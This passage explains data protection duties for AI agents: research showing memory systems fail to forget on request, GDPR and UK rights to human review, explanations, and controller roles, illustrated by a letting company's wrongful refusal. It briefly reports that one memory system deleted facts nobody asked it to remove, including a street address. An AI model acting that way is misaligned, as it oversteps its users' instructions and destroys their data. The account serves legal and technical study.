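A clerk might tell the agent to forget the eviction. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such requests on six memory systems, each with up to three language models. They wrote 135 requests into long artificial conversations and compared each conversation with a version that lacked the request, so that a system got no credit for forgetting what it had never stored. To pass, a system had to stop revealing the information, even under trick questions, and still retain unrelated facts. The best result was two requests out of 135 (1.5 per cent), and most systems passed none.

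The test is strict, since one wrong answer is enough to fail a request, and it doesn't cover agents that use tools. But the systems failed for basic reasons. Several couldn't delete anything in response to a message, and some stored the request to forget as another memory. One deleted facts that nobody had asked it to remove, including a street address.

Requests to replace a fact with a new one, which are the closest to rectification, worked better. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9 per cent of the time. But the old value was still in memory, and no system withstood more than 30.5 per cent of attempts to extract it. An agent that correctly answers "the landlord sold the flat" may therefore still hold the earlier record of an eviction.

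Commercial chatbots have similar gaps. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and asked the chatbot to forget it, but Copilot mentioned it again because it was still in the chat history. In Google's Gemini, the user's city could still be inferred from the chatbot's replies after the messages naming it were deleted. The AEPD likewise distinguishes between switching off an agent's memory and telling the agent to disregard what is in it.

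#### Deleting the copies as well

Searching the memory for similar text is an improvement, but it is hard to decide how broad the search should be. A narrow search for "eviction" misses a memory that says "high-risk", while a broad one removes harmless memories. In one of Ohrimenko's tests, a search broad enough to remove the unwanted facts reduced accuracy on the facts worth keeping from 100 to 25.8 per cent.

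The alternative is to record what was in the model's context when it wrote each memory. When the company deletes a source, the software follows these links and deletes everything derived from it. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, does this. After deletion, it answered 2.5 per cent of questions about the deleted facts correctly, whereas a model with ordinary memory that was only asked to forget them answered at least 96 per cent correctly.

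Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, tested whether deleted information survives in storage. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and let a language model write its own memories from them. Then they deleted the original messages and searched the system as a thief with all its files and current keys might. They recovered 70 of the 71 secrets. Encrypting each item with its own key and destroying the key for the deleted message still left 67 recoverable, because the model had copied the secrets into other memories.

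Their own system, Linera, recovered none. It makes the key of each derived memory depend on the keys of all its sources. Destroying one source's key therefore makes every summary and embedding based on that source unreadable, including copies in old backups, without anyone having to find them.

The drawback is that Linera also destroys memories that only might contain the secret. If the company deletes a random share *p* of all messages, a memory that the model wrote from *f* messages survives with a probability of about (1 − *p*)^*f*. Deleting 1 per cent of messages destroys about 4 per cent of memories based on four messages, but about 63 per cent of those based on a hundred. In the experiment, deleting 1 per cent destroyed 73.0 per cent of memories when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8 per cent when it worked from four messages at a time. The model could rewrite the lost memories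 from the remaining messages, which restored the quality of its answers to the earlier level.

Links between memories help only if they are complete. Zhao and colleagues found that, without such repair, between 69.8 and 94.3 per cent of invalidated memories stayed exposed to the agent. Their method reduced this to zero, but only if the system had recorded every influence. The applicant's eviction could also have entered the memory from both the agent's inference and the shared database, so deleting one source would leave the other. No method can reach a copy that has already left the system, such as the landlord's email.

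The letting company can avoid much of this work by keeping less data. Its agent can assess an application without remembering previous ones, so the company could give each application its own memory and delete that memory when the case closes. If the agent needs example cases, staff can write a few with invented applicants. The company would still have to correct a false eviction record in the file, the email and the shared database, but the error could not affect how the agent assesses other applicants.

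## The affected person's right to human intervention

The letting company found the false eviction record because the applicant complained. When a significant decision is solely automated, the affected person has a legal right to have a human reconsider it. This right makes a fully automated system acceptable only if affected people know about the decision and can find out who is responsible for it. The reviewer also needs a usable record and the power to change both the outcome and its consequences. An agent can undermine each of these conditions.

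### The safeguards in EU and UK law

When a controller relies on a contract or on explicit consent to automate a decision, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives the affected person the right to obtain human intervention from the controller, express a point of view and contest the decision. If the controller instead relies on a law that authorises the decision, that law must include suitable safeguards.

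In the UK, Article 22C covers all significant decisions that are based on personal data and solely automated. It lists the same three safeguards and adds a fourth, information about the decision. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the government can make regulations that require further safeguards or rule a particular measure inadequate, but they can't amend Article 22C. The safeguards matter more in the UK than in the EU because a UK company usually needs no exception to automate a decision.

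The ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains what each safeguard involves. The company must give people information about their own case, so repeating the privacy notice is not enough. People must be able to supply facts the company missed, and the reviewer must be able to change the decision. The ICO expects people to use several of these rights at once, as an applicant would by writing "I was never evicted, here is a letter from my old landlord, please look at this again." Spot checks don't count as human intervention on request, because the affected person doesn't initiate them.

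UK police law sometimes requires human review even when nobody has requested it. If informing someone about a decision would harm an investigation, for example, the police can withhold the safeguards, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A letting company could also review some refusals that nobody has challenged, which would help applicants who don't know how to complain.

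### What an explanation must contain

Contesting a decision is difficult without knowing the reasons for it. The leading EU case on explanations began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found CK not creditworthy enough. Yet the score the agency later disclosed to CK indicated very good credit. The agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight and cited trade secrecy as a reason not to reveal more.

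In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must show which of their data the controller used. Its main purpose is to let them express their view and contest the decision. The controller may not withhold the explanation on the grounds that the system is complex.

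An expert in the Austrian proceedings wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula and a list of scores calculated in the same way over a year. But the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is an adequate explanation. It suggested that the controller could instead say how far different personal data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the score it disclosed differed from the assessment behind the refusal.

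If the controller thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

A log of all 12 of the agent's tool calls would probably be too detailed to count as an explanation. A summary by the language model would be easier to read, but it might give plausible reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal. The letting company should therefore base the explanation on its records of which documents the agent retrieved and which figures it took from them.

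It is also harder to say what would have changed the result because, as the AEPD warns, an agent can act differently each time it receives the same input. Suppose the company reruns an unchanged application 20 times, without letting the agent contact anyone, and the agent refuses it 13 times. It would be misleading to tell the applicant that €200 more in monthly income would have secured the flat, since running the agent again might have done so. If the agent refuses only three times out of 20 with the higher income, income clearly matters. But the company should also admit that the original refusal was partly due to chance, which is by itself a good reason for a person to reconsider it.

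An explanation can also reveal someone else's data. If the agent used the credit report of someone with the same name, a letter detailing the debts would disclose a stranger's finances to the applicant. The company could more safely name the credit bureau and say that its report showed unpaid debts. An applicant without debts would recognise the mistake, and the company could compare the dates of birth before disclosing more.

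### Knowing that there was a decision

Applicants can't challenge a decision they don't know about. If the agent never opens an email because its first line looks unpromising, the sender may assume that the flat went to someone else. An assessment in the shared database is even harder to detect, because the applicant may only hear from the agencies that read it. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when an organisation uses people's data without their knowledge.

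This also happens with simpler systems. Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO found that many employers don't give candidates clear information about automated decisions in recruitment, and that employers don't consistently let candidates challenge them. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO wants candidates to know when employers use automation, how accurate it is and what safeguards exist. The ICO accepts that too much detail could help candidates "game the system". That is a weak argument against explaining a refusal that has already happened, especially when the reasons concern verifiable facts such as debts.

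The letting company can reply to everyone on its list of received applications, not just those on the agent's list of completed assessments, so that applicants whose emails the agent skipped also get an answer. Each refusal should state whether a person reviewed it before it went out and how to challenge it. The company should also tell applicants when it writes an assessment to the shared database, and who can read it.

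Article 22(3) doesn't apply if a clerk meaningfully reviewed the refusal beforehand. The applicant can then still request access to the data or have errors corrected, but can't use Article 22(3) to demand a second review. A company that exaggerates its clerk's role therefore avoids both the restrictions on automated decisions and the duty to reconsider them.

### Finding who is responsible

A letting company's refusal of an applicant may depend on a model from one supplier, software from another and data from a credit bureau. The ICO holds organisations responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate into their systems. The ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The letting company therefore has to answer for the refusal even if the fault lies in the supplier's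 model.

The other organisations' duties depend on what the agent exchanges with them and why. The AEPD works through several cases:

- **Looking up general information:** a service that provides opening hours has no role under data protection law if it receives no personal data and can't link the request to a user.
- **Processing text:** a translation service that receives personal data for the controller's task is a processor. Even if the text itself contains no personal data, the service is a processor if it links requests to a user to remember the context.
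- **Obtaining someone's records:** when an agent retrieves an employee's bill from a car rental company, one controller is disclosing data to another.
- **Sending records to an organisation with its own purposes:** a clinic and the insurer that receives its treatment data are both controllers.

One organisation can have several roles. If the letting company's agent asks a model supplier about tenancy law, the question may contain no personal data. When the agent then sends a payslip for analysis, the supplier acts as a processor. If the supplier decides to use the payslip to train its own models, it becomes a controller for that use. According to the AEPD, such further uses can be lawful, but the letting company has to check them.

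| Organisation | Usual role | What the applicant can ask it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Letting company | Controller | Explain and reconsider its refusal, and correct its own records |
| Supplier of the agent or model | Processor for the company's task | Pass the request to the company, and answer for any use of the data for its own purposes |
| Credit bureau | Separate controller | Give access to its file and correct errors in it |
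| Other letting agencies | Separate controllers | Reconsider their own automated refusals and correct their copies |

The boundaries are still uncertain. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page call for evidence on agents, which the ICO opened in October 2026. In one of its 30 requests, the ICO asked what developers should tell the organisations using their agents so that everyone's role is clear (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). The answers will inform a statutory code. Courts will have to take the finished code into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

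Applicants shouldn't have to work out which organisation does what. The AEPD expects the controller to document how data flows between the organisations and each one's role. With that record, the letting company can give applicants a single contact address and name the bureau that supplied the report. The ICO's draft recommends telling people if another controller's data influenced the decision.

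### A record the reviewer can use

The ICO recommends giving the reviewer all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, plus anything the affected person adds. It also recommends an audit trail of the key decision points. If the system considered alternatives, the organisation should understand why the system didn't choose them.

Within days of a refusal, the agent may have added to its memory or the supplier may have updated the model, so a reviewer who runs the application again may get a different answer. The company should save the state of each case when the agent refuses it, including the documents, the instructions, the model version and any memory entries the agent used. The ICO has asked for evidence on tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later changes. Such logs would protect applicants against a company that alters the record after a complaint, but they don't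 prove that the original entries were correct.

Deadlines can leave the reviewer with no record of the decision. Suppose a company refuses an applicant on 2 March and keeps its detailed records for 30 days. On 10 March, the applicant asks for an explanation under the right of access. The company may take a month to answer, so the explanation could arrive as late as 10 April, nine days after the company deleted the records a reviewer would need. The company can avoid this by including the explanation in the refusal and suspending deletion as soon as an applicant asks about the decision.

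The record should also include what staff told the agent to do. The AEPD notes that a justified access request may cover users' prompts. If a clerk typed "find a reason to turn this one down", the reviewer needs to know, because the problem is then the clerk's instruction rather than the credit report.

### Changing the outcome and its consequences

A reviewer at the letting company can withdraw the refusal, correct the company's entry in the shared database and offer the applicant the flat, but only if it is still available. The reviewer can't change the credit bureau's files or order another agency to accept the applicant, because Article 22(3) provides for human intervention "on the part of the controller", and the bureau and other agencies are separate controllers.

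The ICO's draft advises organisations to consider how far people can reverse or reduce a decision's effects within a certain time. The legal deadline of a month is far too long for rental applications. The company could wait three days after sending refusals before it signs a tenancy agreement. With forty applicants per flat, it lets five flats a day, so about 15 agreements would be waiting at any time. Tenants often move in weeks after they are accepted, so the delay might do little harm, although successful applicants would have to wait to be sure of the flat.

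The company could require agencies that use the shared database, by contract, to suspend any refusal based on an entry under review. This would work better than sending a correction afterwards, but only with agencies that have signed such a contract. If another agency has already let the flat to someone else, the applicant may have to seek compensation.

Even fairly reliable safeguards miss many errors when all of them have to work. Suppose the agent's ten wrong recommendations in a day are all refusals. The right can help an applicant only if the applicant knows there was an automated decision and finds the right organisation, and the reviewer has a usable record and can still change the result. If each of these four conditions holds in 80 per cent of the cases that met the previous ones, the right could help 10 × 0.8⁴, or about four, applicants. If only half of them ask for a review, it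 helps two. If the company explained its decisions so badly that only 20 per cent of applicants knew there had been an automated decision, the right could help only about one of the ten, even if everyone who knew asked for a review.

### One request from receipt to answer

Suppose the letting company refuses an applicant on 2 March because of debts owed by someone with the same name. The company relies on the contract exception. In its letter, it discloses that no clerk reviewed the refusal, names the credit bureau and gives an address for challenges. On 3 March, the applicant replies: "I have no debts. Can someone please check this?"

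This is a valid request even though it doesn't mention Article 22. But if the company's agent also answers emails, it might classify the message as a routine complaint and reply that the company has already considered the application carefully. The software should therefore send a named member of staff every reply to a refusal, rather than let the agent choose which ones to forward. That person acknowledges the request, suspends deletion of the records and puts the tenancy agreement on hold.

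The company must respond without undue delay and by 3 April at the latest. If the case is complex, it can extend the deadline by two months, to 3 June, but it must tell the applicant about the extension and the reasons for it by 3 April. The EU and the UK have the same limits. An extension would be hard to justify for comparing two dates of birth.

On 4 March, a reviewer who didn't help configure the agent opens the application, the payslips, the bank statements and the credit report as the bureau sent it. The reviewer forms a view before reading the agent's assessment, then checks the log to see how the agent ordered the report. The dates of birth don't match. The applicant shouldn't have to prove they have no debts, since the company can see that it used the wrong report.

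Removing the namesake's debts eliminates the reason for the refusal, but the reviewer still has to decide whether to accept the applicant, because another applicant may have a stronger case. The reviewer should compare the applications again as if the debts had never appeared. If this applicant should have come first, the company can still offer them the flat because nobody has signed the agreement. The company should also withdraw its assessment from the shared database and tell the agencies that read it.

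The answer, sent on 5 March, explains the mistake, gives the new decision and lists the agencies that saw the old assessment. If one of them has also refused the applicant automatically, the applicant has to ask that agency for a review, which starts a separate one-month deadline. The letting company can support the request by confirming its mistake in writing. If the reviewer had upheld the refusal, the answer would have had to give reasons and explain how to complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

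With forty applicants per flat, the company refuses about 195 of its 200 daily applicants. If 5 per cent of those refused ask for a review and each review takes 30 minutes, the company needs nearly five hours of staff time a day. The ICO recommends monitoring the results of reviews, because frequent changes may indicate a problem with the system. If reviewers change two of ten contested refusals, the error rate among all refusals may be lower than 20 per cent, because people who know that the company has made a mistake are probably more likely to complain.

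### People who never chose the agent

Someone who emails a friend may not know that the friend's agent reads the inbox. If the message mentions an illness or a divorce, the agent might save the details in its memory. The sender usually has no right to human intervention, because reading or storing a message isn't a significant decision about them. They can have rights of access and erasure, but these are of little use if they don't know the agent exists.

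The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), issued in Ireland on 4 December, reports that several technology companies had planned to train AI models on data that their agents or other personalised tools extracted from private messages. After talks with the regulator, they committed not to do so. The regulator considers such training a serious intrusion on users and non-users and a breach of the GDPR. It also obtained commitments from several companies not to train on special category data.

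These commitments cover only model training. They don't prevent an agent from reading a friend's message, storing a summary or forwarding it to another service. The regulator says it will continue to examine other data protection issues with agents. It also reminds people of their right to opt out of model training and encourages users to learn how each company's opt-out works. However, someone who messages a user but has no account with the provider may have no setting to change.

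Providers could do more to protect correspondents by design. An agent looking for a flight confirmation could search for messages from the airline instead of reading the whole inbox. It could use other people's details for the current task without saving them in long-term memory. It could also ask the user before sending a correspondent's data to another service, although Zhang and colleagues' study suggests that users are poor judges of harm to others. A contact form would let non-users ask the provider about their data, but someone would first have to tell them about the agent.

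The position is different if the agent decides something important about the sender. Suppose a landlord's agent reads enquiries and deletes those from people it rates as unreliable. The senders may be subject to significant decisions that are solely automated, even though they thought they were writing to a person. The landlord has to tell them about the decision and offer a way to challenge it.

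### The exemption for purely personal use

The landlord has these duties because letting property is a commercial activity. The GDPR doesn't apply when an individual processes personal data for purely personal or household purposes, and UK law has the same exemption. Someone who uses an agent to sort family emails or plan a birthday party therefore doesn't have to answer access requests from relatives. The AEPD leaves domestic use out of its guidance on agents, though it notes that such use may still create legal duties.

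The word "purely" limits the exemption. If a freelancer uses one mailbox for clients and family, the exemption can cover the agent's work on the family messages but not on the client messages. An employee who connects an agent to a work mailbox is handling the employer's data, so the use isn't personal even if the employee has a personal subscription to the agent.

The Court of Justice has also interpreted the exemption narrowly. In 2003, it held that the exemption didn't cover a Swedish church volunteer who published details about colleagues on a website, because anyone on the internet could read them. In 2014, it reached the same conclusion about a home security camera that also filmed the street. An agent could also take its user outside the exemption. If a user asked it to organise a party, for example, the agent might put the guest list and everyone's phone numbers on a public page.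 The user may still be legally responsible for the publication, even without having chosen it.

The exemption for personal or household processing covers the individual user, not the company that provides the agent. According to the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to organisations that provide the means for such processing. A provider that uses a correspondent's message for its own purposes, such as improving a product, is responsible for that use. Its duties are less clear when it only follows the user's instructions, because a processor normally acts for a controller who also has duties under the GDPR, and here the user is exempt. A correspondent who wants a message removed from the agent's memory may then have no better option than to ask the user to delete it.
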